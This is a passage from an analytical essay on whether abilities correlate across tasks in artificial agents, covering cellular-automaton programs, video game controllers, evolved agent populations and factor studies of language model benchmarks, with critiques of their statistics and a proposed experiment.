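Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *Is Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns (SLODR) Meaningful for Artificial Agents?*, built his worlds from cellular automata. Each world is a ring of 21 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new value that depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. Each rule counts as one task.

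An agent occupies one cell and sees the two cells beside it. At each step it can move left, move right or stay, and it can leave its cell alone, flip it, or set it to 0 or 1. The rule then updates the ring, and the agent receives a reward for the 1s around it:

$$\text{reward} = \sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{\sigma_{p+j}+\sigma_{p-j}}{2^{\,j+1}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's position and $\sigma$ is the content of a cell. A 1 next to the agent is worth 1/4, a 1 two cells away is worth 1/8, and so on. The agent's score on the task is its average reward over the trial.

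Each agent's program is a random string of 1 to 20 instructions. Of the six kinds of instruction, two move a pointer back or forward through the agent's record of what it has seen. The other four add either 1 or the recorded bit to one of two counters, which determine where the agent moves and what it writes. The language has no loops, so the programs can only express simple reactions.

Hernández-Orallo tested 400 programs on all 256 rules. The average correlation between tasks was 0.146 when every ring started with the same pattern. In his 2019 paper, Hernández-Orallo used random starting patterns and obtained 0.125. About 91% of the 32,640 pairs of tasks correlated positively. (Both papers give exactly the same number of positive pairs, 29,612, although their averages differ, so one of them may have repeated the other's count by mistake.)

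This is close to a positive manifold, but the cause is rather trivial. Every task rewards the same thing, so programs that tend to write 1s do better under most rules than programs that tend to write 0s. Hernández-Orallo tested this explanation by reversing the reward half the time, so that the agent then had to surround itself with 0s. He also let the programs see whether their last reward had been above 0.25, so they could find out which goal applied. With 256 new random programs, the average correlation fell to 0.004.

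The shared advantage seems to have disappeared, because the factor's share of the variance in a one-factor model also fell, from 16% to 1%. That is no more than chance would produce, since the largest eigenvalue for 256 agents and 256 unrelated tasks is about 4, or 1.6% of the variance. An average correlation near zero would not be enough to show this. If he had reversed the reward for half of the tasks, writing 1s would have helped on 128 tasks and hurt on the other 128. The positive correlations within each half would then have cancelled the negative ones between the halves, even though a single habit still explained much of the variance.

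A genetic algorithm also starts with random genomes, so these results roughly describe a population at generation zero. They show that abilities can correlate before any selection, simply because all the tasks use the same scoring rule.

### Controllers from a video game competition

For the second population, Hernández-Orallo used results from the 2015 general video game AI competition, in which programs called controllers play games they haven't seen before. A controller receives a description of the game's current state and can simulate the results of various moves. The data cover 23 controllers and 49 games with five levels each. He treated each of the 245 levels as a task, and each controller attempted each task five times.

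The average correlation was 0.106, and 58% of the 29,890 pairwise correlations were positive. One factor explained 22% of the variance. Hernández-Orallo concluded that the controllers were highly specialised and that the best ones were not really general-purpose players.

The data are too noisy to support that conclusion firmly. If a controller has a 50% chance of winning a level, its measured success rate after five attempts will typically be off by about 22 percentage points. With only 23 controllers, about a third of the correlations would be negative by chance even if every true correlation were 0.106. On some levels, every controller failed. Hernández-Orallo added tiny random numbers to all the scores so that he could calculate correlations for those levels, but their scores then consisted entirely of noise. If this affected a fifth of the levels, the average correlation among the rest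 would be about 0.17.

The controllers' differences also came from their programmers. Some used sophisticated tree search, some used simple search, and one, judging by its name, chose its moves at random. Others, such as "sampleGA", seem to have used evolutionary algorithms to plan moves within a game, but the controllers themselves were not an evolved population.

Hernández-Orallo also discusses systems that recognise the kind of problem they face and pass it to a specialised program. Such a system could do well on every game in the competition without a single method that worked on all of them. Adding a few of these systems to the population would probably raise the correlations, because they would outperform most other controllers on most games.

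### Whether correlations weaken among the more able agents

Hernández-Orallo mainly asked whether Spearman's law of diminishing returns, which says that correlations between test scores are weaker among more able people, also holds for artificial agents. He ranked the agents by average score, divided them into overlapping groups, and calculated the average correlation in each group.

Among the random programs, the correlations were higher in the most able and least able groups than in the middle groups. In his 2019 paper, they also fell slightly overall as ability rose, but he attributed this to differences in how much the groups' average scores varied. Among the controllers he saw no clear trend, although some of the slopes he reported were slightly negative, such as −0.04 with a margin of 0.03.

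The connection between correlation and variance follows from arithmetic. For $k$ tasks with rescaled scores and an average correlation of $\bar r$, the variance of the agents' averages is $\bar r + (1-\bar r)/k$, which is also the first component's share when all correlations are equal. This gives 0.110 for the controllers and 0.128 for the random programs, exactly the variances that Hernández-Orallo reports. Choosing agents with similar average scores therefore automatically lowers the correlation. This also explains why his smaller groups had lower correlations, which he attributed to sample size. The middle groups had the lowest correlations because average scores bunch in the middle of a bell-shaped distribution, so a group of a given size covers a narrower range there than at either end.

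He then gave harder tasks to the more able groups. For the cellular automata, he defined a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest program that performed as well as the top 10%. With reversed rewards, the correlation now rose with ability, but only by about 0.01. For the games, the official level numbers had almost no relation to difficulty, so he used the controllers' failure rate instead. The correlation then rose significantly with ability under two of the six ways of grouping the controllers. The five best controllers had an average correlation of about 0.13 on the 53 hardest tasks.

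In 2016 Hernández-Orallo suggested a "universal law of augmenting returns", under which correlations grow stronger as agents become more able. In 2019 he concluded more cautiously that the data showed no diminishing returns but didn't clearly support augmenting returns either. This caution seems right, because the groups overlapped so much that the fitted trends are less certain than their margins of error suggest. For example, any two groups of 20 drawn from the 23 controllers had at least 17 members in common.

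### A measure of one agent's generality

A correlation can't describe a single agent. Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues therefore proposed a measure of individual generality in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). It starts with the agent's success rate $\psi(h)$ on tasks of difficulty $h$. The area under this curve is the agent's *capability*:

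$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

The measure then asks how close the agent comes to solving everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. The *spread* is zero for an agent that does exactly this, and *generality* is one divided by the spread:

$$S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

Four invented agents show how the formulas work:

| Agent | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
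|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | Half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| C | Only tasks with difficulties from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| D | Everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |

A, B and C are equally capable, but A is far more general. A and D are equally general, though A is much more capable. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which set out an earlier version of the measure, makes the same comparison between an agent perfect up to difficulty 5 and one perfect up to difficulty 2.

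Real data also showed that capability and generality can vary separately. Among 496 people who solved perceptual mazes, the correlation between capability and a rescaled version of generality was only 0.03. On a test of continuing or completing letter series, two computer programs based on arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the 48 humans. The programs solved some hard series that fit this approach and failed on easy ones that didn't. Among the humans, more capable people tended to be more general (correlation 0.36).

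The measure has two weaknesses as a test of breadth. Agent B's generality would be 0.20 whether it solved every maze and no memory task or a random half of both, so the measure can't distinguish specialisation from inconsistency. The result also depends on how researchers define difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues analysed 419 programs that classify iris flowers. The most general program was a type of decision tree under one definition of difficulty and a support vector machine, which works quite differently, under another.

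*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) builds on this approach and argues that evaluations of AI models need to measure generality but don't need to assume an underlying intelligence.

If every agent in a population is perfectly general in this sense, a more capable agent solves everything that a less capable one does, so no two tasks can correlate negatively across the population. But the correlations can still be weak. If 80% of these agents pass an easy task and 20% pass a hard one, the two tasks correlate at 0.25.

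The 2021 paper also gives an evolutionary argument for generality. A species with limited resources should do better by handling two easy situations than one hard one, provided all three are equally common and equally rewarding. This is reasonable, but the condition is strong, because one hard skill can be worth more than several easy ones. The argument also concerns the breadth of a species' abilities rather than the correlations between them.

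### Artificial agents that do evolve

Artificial-life researchers evolve populations by inheritance and selection, but they usually measure things other than a general factor of intelligence. For example, *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator whose agents are neural networks that move around a landscape, eat to gain energy, send messages and program robots. An agent with enough energy can reproduce, and its offspring receives a copy of its network with small random changes and no recombination. The experimenter sets no score to maximise, so selection comes from differences in how much agents eat and reproduce.

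In runs with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents reshaped the landscape into diagonal stripes that produced food, with help from the robots they had programmed. Messages also had more effect on the agents' actions over time. Lu and colleagues measured energy use, the fertility of the land, how often agents ate and how strongly messages affected their actions. These measures describe the population as a whole, and they did not report scores for individual agents on a set of tasks.

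JaxLife would suit such a test because all its agents have identical bodies, so differences in sensor quality couldn't produce the kind of common cause that links the wall-following robots' scores. The connections in an agent's network also don't change during its life, so skills can't strengthen one another through growth of those connections, as mutualism requires.

*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes similar work at Harvard's Kempner Institute, led by Aaron Walsman with Joseph Bejjani as first author. Thousands of agents live on a grid, where they need food and water and can fight over them. They change only by mutation and receive no reward signal. The researchers varied the agents' sensors and the size of the world. When food and water were far apart, agents with better sensors, such as an internal compass, reliably evolved to make long trips between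 them. In small worlds, useful behaviours sometimes appeared and then vanished because of early accidents or harmful mutations. The article reports which behaviours evolved but doesn't give individual agents' scores across several tasks.

Hahm (2022), in *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species*, argues against selecting agents by an explicit score, because no numerical measure of intelligence is widely accepted and a population that evolves to maximise any one number is likely to find shortcuts and lose generality. This objection is sensible, but researchers can still let agents evolve freely and test copies of them afterwards.

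No published study appears to do this and also track the correlation between scores on different tasks as the population evolves. Recent work on general factors in artificial agents, such as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, is mostly about language models.

### How to test an evolving population

Researchers could test directly for a general factor with fairly little computation. They could evolve populations of 200 small neural networks and give every agent the same ten tasks, such as finding a route, remembering a signal or choosing the larger of two amounts. They would select agents using only other problems of the same ten kinds. Each kind of task would need its own scoring rule, because a shared rule was enough to make random programs' scores correlate across tasks.

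The experiment would vary selection and the structure of the genome. Selection could favour performance on one kind of task, favour total performance on all ten, or be absent, with the program choosing parents at random. The genome could be shared, so that all tasks use the same connections, or modular, with a separate block of connections for each kind of task. This makes six conditions with 20 runs each, or 120 runs in total.

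If the populations started from random networks, agents evolving without selection would never become competent, and most of their scores would stay at the bottom of the scale. It would be better to first evolve 20 moderately competent populations with each type of genome, then continue each population under all three kinds of selection. The researchers would have to test the populations without selection early, before accumulated mutations ruined their performance.

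The earlier models of mutation and selection suggest what to expect:

| Selection | Average correlation with a shared genome | Average correlation with a modular genome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Positive, because most mutations harm several tasks | About zero |
| One kind of task | Probably between the other two | About zero |
| All ten kinds | Lower, and negative if there are enough trade-offs | About zero or slightly negative |

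These predictions could easily be wrong. Selection on many tasks might gradually build general machinery, so that a typical mutation would affect more tasks than before. The correlation could then rise above its level without selection.

The researchers could check this by taking one evolved agent, making 200 copies with a different random mutation in each, and testing the copies. The correlations across the copies would show how new mutations act. If the correlations in the evolving population were different, that would be mostly due to selection and chance. The researchers should repeat both tests at several points in each run, because the correlation changes as selection uses up variation.

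They should also test all 200 agents rather than only the best ones, since choosing agents by their total score lowers the correlation. Noise would be much less of a problem than in animal studies, because identical copies of an agent can attempt a task hundreds of times without hunger, boredom or practice affecting the scores.

Sampling error is harder to avoid. With 200 unrelated agents, a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.07. If ten tasks were uncorrelated, the average of their 45 pairwise correlations would have a standard error of only about 0.01. But agents in an evolving population are relatives, so the true error is much larger. Suppose a population with a modular genome consists of two equally large families, and the difference between them accounts for 30% of the variance in every task. Each pair of tasks then correlates at +0.3 if the same family is better at both,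 and at −0.3 if each family is better at one. If chance decides which family is better at each task, the average correlation will typically be about 0.045 above or below zero, over four times the standard error for unrelated agents.

The unit of replication is therefore the run, so 20 runs of 200 agents provide 20 independent observations of the average correlation, not 4,000. If that average had a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the mean for each condition would have a standard error of about 0.02. The experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.09 between two conditions, or a somewhat smaller difference if populations with the same ancestors gave similar results.

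Another reason not to pool agents from different runs is that runs, like species, can differ in average ability. Such differences would make the pooled scores correlate even if abilities were unrelated within each run.

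## Correlations across tasks among language models

Most of the evidence on general factors in machines comes from language models, which researchers have tested on far more tasks than any evolved population of agents. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Developers usually describe its size by its number of *parameters*, the network's adjustable values. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with known answers. In a factor study, the score table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

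These tables combine models from many developers and several years. The models' scores can correlate simply because some groups are better on average than others, as can also happen with agents pooled from different evolutionary runs.

### How far language models resemble an evolving population

Copying is common among models whose parameters are public. Anyone can download such a model and train it a little further, which is called fine-tuning, so the new model starts as an exact copy of its parent. People also merge models by combining their parameters, which resembles recombination, and quantise them by storing the parameters less precisely, which produces near-clones. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the website Hugging Face, and notes that many are fine-tuned, merged or quantised versions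 of a small number of base models.

Inheritance is less direct among the companies' own flagship models. A company that trains a new model from scratch can reuse designs, methods and training text from earlier models without reusing any parameters. Companies also copy published ideas from one another, so an improvement can spread between models that have no common ancestor.

Most random mutations in organisms are harmful, whereas developers change language models in ways they expect to help and have little reason to release the failures. Mutation load is therefore an unlikely explanation for correlations among language models, which differ more obviously in size, training data and computing power.

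Developers select which models to release, and users select which ones to build on. Benchmark scores presumably influence both choices. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones and optimise it for benchmarks they already know. Released models are therefore more like a selectively bred population than a wild one, and the correlations between their scores partly reflect what developers were aiming for.

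### What the factor studies found

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), covered 29 models. Ryan Burnell wrote it with three colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo and Andrew Conway, who helped develop process overlap theory. Scores on the tasks reportedly correlated at 0.56 on average, and the analysis produced several factors rather than one. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), Kearns notes that the factor model fitted those data poorly and suspects that the small sample was the cause.

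In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, after removing near-duplicates from an initial 3,862 models. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. They had expected four broad abilities below the general factor, as in Carroll's hierarchy, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

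Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation between human tests at 0.45 to 0.50. Tests correlate more strongly among language models, partly because their abilities can be measured more reliably: a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. The language model tests had a median reliability of 0.97, while Ilić and Gignac estimate 0.75 to 0.80 for human subtests in practice. Correcting the human correlations for measurement noise would raise them to about 0.6, closing roughly half the gap.

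The choice of tests probably explains some of the rest. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Its three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. But the lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, was also between tests with similar content, two sets of elementary mathematics questions from the same part of MMLU.

The sample also seems to include many models that were close to guessing. On the European history test, which has four options per question, scores had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, and their distribution suggests two clusters, one low and one high. Two clusters can produce a strong correlation between tests even if the scores are unrelated within each cluster. For example, if half the models averaged 25% on both tests and the other half averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 10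 points within each half, the correlation across all the models would be 0.88.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, examined the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a website that compares models. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. This implies an average correlation of about 0.75 between benchmarks.

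*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports the highest share of variance explained by the first component, 90%, for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. Shares from batteries with different numbers of tests aren't comparable, so the table gives average correlations. Two of the studies recalculated the correlations while controlling for another variable.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | With a control |
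|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | About 0.75 | |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | About 0.87 | 0.71 (release date) |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 0.48 (size) |

All of these averages are well above the 0.42 for the Wechsler subtests and the 0.185 for other animals. Language models clearly show a strong positive manifold, but it is harder to say how much of it would remain among models of the same age, size and ancestry.

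### Release date

Later models tend to be better at everything, which makes any two benchmarks correlate in a sample that spans several years. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each of its five benchmarks. Scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose by 34 percentage points a year.

The paper fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations remained positive. Progress over time therefore doesn't fully explain the general factor among these 19 models. But the models above the line on every benchmark may simply be the large and expensive ones, since developers release big and small models in the same month.

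### Size

Kearns controlled for model size in a much larger sample from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The 19 tests came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. For each test, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across tests. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations between a few pairs of tests became slightly negative.

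Size can account for almost half of what the tests share, even though controlling for it lowers the correlation by only a quarter. In Kearns's data, size explained 47% of the variance in the strongest factor. Suppose the tests correlate at 0.64 because of that factor alone. Removing the 47% of the factor that goes with size lowers the covariance between two tests from 0.64 to 0.337. It also lowers each test's variance from 1 to 0.697, so the new correlation is 0.337/0.697, or 0.48, which is the value Kearns found.

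Ilić and Gignac found a weaker relation. The number of parameters correlated with their general factor at 0.54, or 0.62 using ranks, and the gains were steepest below about 10 billion parameters. They also cite an experiment with Google's PaLM 2, in which researchers varied the number of parameters from 3.86 billion to 16.1 billion and tested the models on 27 benchmarks. Performance improved with size, though not linearly on every benchmark. The experiment is better evidence of a common cause than anything available for human *g*, because researchers cannot enlarge a person's brain and retest them.

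Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale and calls it illusory. The factor does seem to be partly a proxy for scale, but that doesn't make it an illusion. A factor extracted from the readings of many thermometers is a proxy for temperature in the same way, and we wouldn't call it illusory. Size is a real difference between models that affects many tasks. Size also leaves more than half of the factor unexplained, and parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because models of equal size can differ greatly in how much text they learned from.

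Kearns also argues that the dominant factor disappears from a model that includes size. In the original analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tests shared. In the new one, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. But Kearns had also rescaled the scores to stretch out differences near the top and bottom of each test, and a model that used the rescaled scores but left out size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The rescaling, rather than size, seems to have removed the dominant factor. The factors in these models could also correlate with one another, so there might still be a general factor above them.

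Hardy and colleagues analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks on the same leaderboard. They compared several factor structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They then estimated the effect of model size, allowing for differences between contributors and types of fine-tuning. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, and this estimate was very stable across samples of questions. Size had almost no effect on the factors specific to BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but it did raise scores on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This suggests that larger models gain extra factual knowledge on top of their general advantage.

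### Shared base models

Like related agents in an evolving population, language models with shared ancestry give less certain correlations than the same number of independent models would. Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 entries, with 100 derived from each of ten base models, and the base model accounts for 70% of the variance in every task. The measured correlation between two unrelated tasks would still typically be about 0.22 above or below zero. The typical error would be about 0.03 with 1,000 independent models, and about 0.22 with only 20.

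Shared ancestry raises correlations across tasks if some base models are better than others at nearly everything, which seems likely when they differ in size and training. Most of the entries could then reflect the differences between a few base models.

Ilić and Gignac tried to deal with this by removing models with similar names and the same number of parameters. They report very similar results for samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, so obvious duplicates don't explain the strong correlations. But models with different names can derive from the same base. The median model in the smallest sample had 7.24 billion parameters, close to the size of Mistral 7B, a popular base model, and many models in that sample may well have been derived from it.

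Hardy and colleagues instead controlled for differences between contributors, the people and organisations that submitted models. Contributors explained about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for model architecture. This control doesn't fully remove the effect of shared ancestry either, because different contributors often start from the same base model. A more direct test would calculate correlations separately among the descendants of each base model, which share its original training.

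### Training for the test

Developers train their models towards popular benchmarks, which can raise or lower the correlations between scores. If some developers prepare for every benchmark in a battery and others for none, the first group's models will score higher on all of them, and the benchmarks will correlate even if the models don't otherwise differ. If each developer concentrates on different benchmarks, the correlations will fall. Test questions can also leak into the training text by accident, and models trained on more text probably encounter more of them.

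Fine-tuning may improve one skill while weakening another. Hardy and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions greatly improved the part of performance specific to an instruction-following benchmark. The training was also associated with worse performance on the part specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off between the two skills. The improvement was consistent across samples of questions, but the loss was much less consistent, so the trade-off needs more evidence.

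Benchmarks also become too easy. When most models score above 90%, the small differences that remain are more likely to come from ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, and they correlate less with scores on other benchmarks. Researchers then switch to harder benchmarks, so a change in the general factor over time may partly reflect a change in the tests.

### The reported fall of the general factor

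*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gets its title from a comparison of periods. It analysed the same four benchmarks in each one, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | First component | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.73 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 0.43 |

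The paper attributes the decline to specialisation. In the first period, developers mostly built larger versions of the same design. Later they introduced new designs, including models that work through a problem at length before answering, and more specialised training.

Four models are far too few to show this. If four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component in a sample of four models would explain roughly 60% of the variance by chance, close to the 64% observed. The average correlation is no more informative. For a single pair of benchmarks, a correlation of 0.43 among four models has a 95% confidence interval from −0.91 to 0.98, which includes the 0.90 of the first period.

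The paper acknowledges that it can't confirm a second factor from four models, but it still treats the second eigenvalue of 1.88 as suggestive. That value can't be right, because four standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 4, and a first component with 64% of it leaves only 1.44 for the others. The eigenvalues in the comparison of periods seem to be too large by a factor of $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of models, probably because two steps of the calculation used different definitions of variance. The corrected value is 1.41. For an even earlier period with three models, the same correction reduces the second eigenvalue from 1.24 to 0.83, which is below the paper's threshold of 1.

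The first two periods in the table make a better comparison. On a battery of five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%. The paper says this must reflect real divergence between models, because each period is too short for general progress to matter. But the first period lasted 13 months and the second only six. At 34 points a year, scores on competition mathematics would rise by about 37 points over the first period and 17 over the second. The models in the first period therefore probably differed more in general ability, which raises correlations.

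The difference in spread wouldn't have to be large. By the formula used for Spearman's two groups of children, the average correlation on four benchmarks would fall from 0.90 to 0.73 even without specialisation if the standard deviation of general ability were 1.8 times as large in the first period as in the second. Chance could also explain much of the fall. A study would need about 56 models in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that size in the correlation between two particular benchmarks.

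Small samples can still show that a very strong factor exists, but they can't reliably show how its strength changes. Among the eight models of the first period, the first eigenvalue was 3.66, while only 5% of shuffled data sets had one above 2.44.

The negative correlations that the paper interprets as trade-offs between skills can be explained by its method. After it removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. When all benchmarks have similar loadings, removing the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. What remains must add up to about zero for every model, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this makes the average remaining correlation about −1/4 even if there are no trade-offs. The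 differences among the correlations are more informative than their average. Competition mathematics and difficult science questions were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and programming, so there may be smaller clusters beneath the general factor.

Even if the correlations did fall, individual models may not have become narrower. Average performance rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. If every model became good at every task, the differences between them would shrink, and the correlations could shrink too, as with the identical generalists.

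The paper's data end in December 2025. Ilić and Gignac collected theirs in March 2024, and Kearns finished in 2025, so none of the three studies covers models released in the second half of 2026.

### Ability or acquired knowledge

Researchers also dispute what the general factor measures. Gignac and another psychologist, Eva Szodorai, have proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to a positive manifold among AI systems, rather than to human-level performance. Even a population of weak models could then show general intelligence. This matches how psychologists use "general intelligence" for people, but it makes it easy to confuse correlations across a population with the breadth of one system's abilities.

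Gignac and Szodorai also suspect that language models show achievement, or expertise, rather than intelligence. In their view, an intelligence test has to present new problems, and a model trained on an enormous amount of text may have seen something very similar to most benchmark questions. A model with more training would then do better on many tests because it knows more.

Ilić and Gignac discuss a stricter test that the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts on human intelligence would write a new battery of tests, and the computer would take it without its programmers adding anything for the purpose. Ilić and Gignac think that recent models partly meet this standard, since developers aren't supposed to train on benchmark questions. But they note that the models often fail to apply what they have learned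 to new cases, and make mistakes that people easily avoid. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites them as having decided in favour of achievement, but they leave the question open and use the neutral term "artificial general ability".

High loadings for knowledge tests don't show whether a general factor among language models reflects knowledge or learning ability, because vocabulary also has one of the highest loadings on *g* in people. Among people with similar schooling, a large vocabulary partly reflects how easily someone learns. Language models differ enormously in how much text they have learned from, so their knowledge is a much poorer guide to how well they learn. Researchers could separate knowledge from learning ability by training models of different sizes on identical text and testing them on problems written afterwards.

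Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models adapted versions of three psychological tests, which are less familiar tasks: abstract pattern puzzles, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. A model's overall score correlated at 0.86 with its average on eleven standard benchmarks. This suggests that the general factor doesn't only reflect stored facts, because knowing more history or biology shouldn't help much with sorting cards. However, the picture version of the pattern puzzles correlated at just 0.09 with the benchmark average. With only ten models, the confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.50 to 0.97 for the overall score and −0.57 to 0.68 for the picture puzzles.

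The models also failed differently from people. In the search task, people had trouble remembering which boxes they had already opened, and did almost perfectly once they could see a record of their moves. The models had that record from the start, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score on one picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description with no new information. Only two of the ten models had difficulty with the same versions of the tasks as people did. A general factor among language models therefore needn't reflect the same abilities as the one in people, even if the correlations look alike.

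*On the Measure of a Model* proposes dropping the question of intelligence. It compares models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many treat as a test of intelligence, with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. People didn't always prefer the model with the higher puzzle score. This is a good reason not to use one test as a stand-in for everything else, but a few reversals are compatible with a strong general factor. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.75 and scores follow a normal distribution, they will rank about 23% of pairs of models in opposite orders.

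## The argument from human evolution to artificial evolution

Language models don't evolve as animals do, and nobody seems to have tracked the correlation between tasks in agents that do. To predict what an evolved population would show, one can argue from the evolved minds we already know, chiefly our own. The argument has four premises:

1. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others.
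2. Evolution explains why.
3. The explanation rests on features of evolution in general, rather than on peculiarities of humans and their relatives.
4. Artificial evolution has those features.

If all four premises are true, abilities should also correlate positively in a population of artificially evolved agents. But if each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%.

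### Human abilities correlate on tasks that humans can do

The positive manifold in people is one of the best-established findings in psychology, so the best objection is about the choice of tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) notes that intelligence tests include only tasks that humans can do, since including others would be pointless. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. If we tested people on sprinting, marathons, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, he would expect all the results to correlate, giving a physical general factor. Yet even the fittest person can't survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they are worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest.

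This point is mainly about breadth. A task that nobody can do has no variance, so leaving it out of a battery doesn't inflate the correlations between the other tasks. The point matters more for other kinds of agents. A battery for evolved agents would need tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible for them, and those tasks might have much less in common than the ones in human batteries.

The fitness analogy also rests on intuition rather than data. Readers of Armstrong's blog post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) argued about a similar "sports quotient". One thought that a 150-pound person would beat a 500-pound person at most sports. Others replied that the heavier person would win at wrestling, and that Olympic athletes have a wide range of body types. Both sides could be right, because a correlation across the whole population can disappear among an elite.

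In the extreme case, the choice of tasks alone determines whether a general factor appears. David Wolpert and William Macready's *no-free-lunch theorems* prove that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose agents guess the next three digits of a sequence of 0s and 1s and get a point for each correct digit. Each of the eight possible continuations counts as a separate task. Any guess, such as 010, scores 3 on one task, 0 on another and 1.5 on average. In a population with one agent for each guess, every agent has the same total score, so the average correlation between tasks is −1/7, or about −0.14, the lowest possible with eight tasks.

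But the theorems weight every possible problem equally, and Chollet notes that the problems we meet in our universe aren't evenly distributed. If only the four continuations that start with 0 occurred, agents that guessed 0 first would have an advantage on every task, and the average correlation would rise to +0.11. Armstrong also finds the theorems uninteresting as they stand, since nobody needs a mind that does well in every environment. The theorems are a poor objection to the claim that human abilities correlate, though the example shows how much a positive correlation can depend on tasks having something in common.

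### Evolution explains human breadth better than human differences

Evolution explains why people can learn chess, navigation and algebra. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes it as the first algorithm to produce general intelligence. But the correlation concerns differences in how well people do, which a capacity that nearly everyone shares can't explain. Humans evolved to have two legs, for example, but that doesn't explain why some people run faster than others.

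Selection can weaken the correlation between abilities by reducing the genetic variation behind it. The inherited part of the correlation comes from variation that selection hasn't removed and from people's choice of partners. So different parts of evolution best explain the breadth of human abilities and the correlation between them.

Genes might also explain little of the correlation. Schooling, nutrition and illness differ between children and affect many abilities, and abilities may strengthen one another as a child develops. How much of the correlation these other causes could explain depends on how heritable the test scores are. In the figures from Procopio and colleagues, cognitive tests correlate at about 0.30, and their genetic correlations are at least 0.60. If each test has a heritability of 0.5, a genetic correlation of 0.60 contributes 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30, which is the whole correlation.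 If the heritability is 0.25, it contributes half.

The best reply is that inherited differences still contribute, and that the other causes act on a brain that evolved. A childhood illness can harm memory and reasoning together because both depend on much of the same tissue. This reply defends a weaker premise, that evolution produced a brain in which many kinds of damage affect several abilities, and that mutation still causes some of that damage. The weaker premise supports the rest of the argument only if other evolved systems also use the same parts for several abilities.

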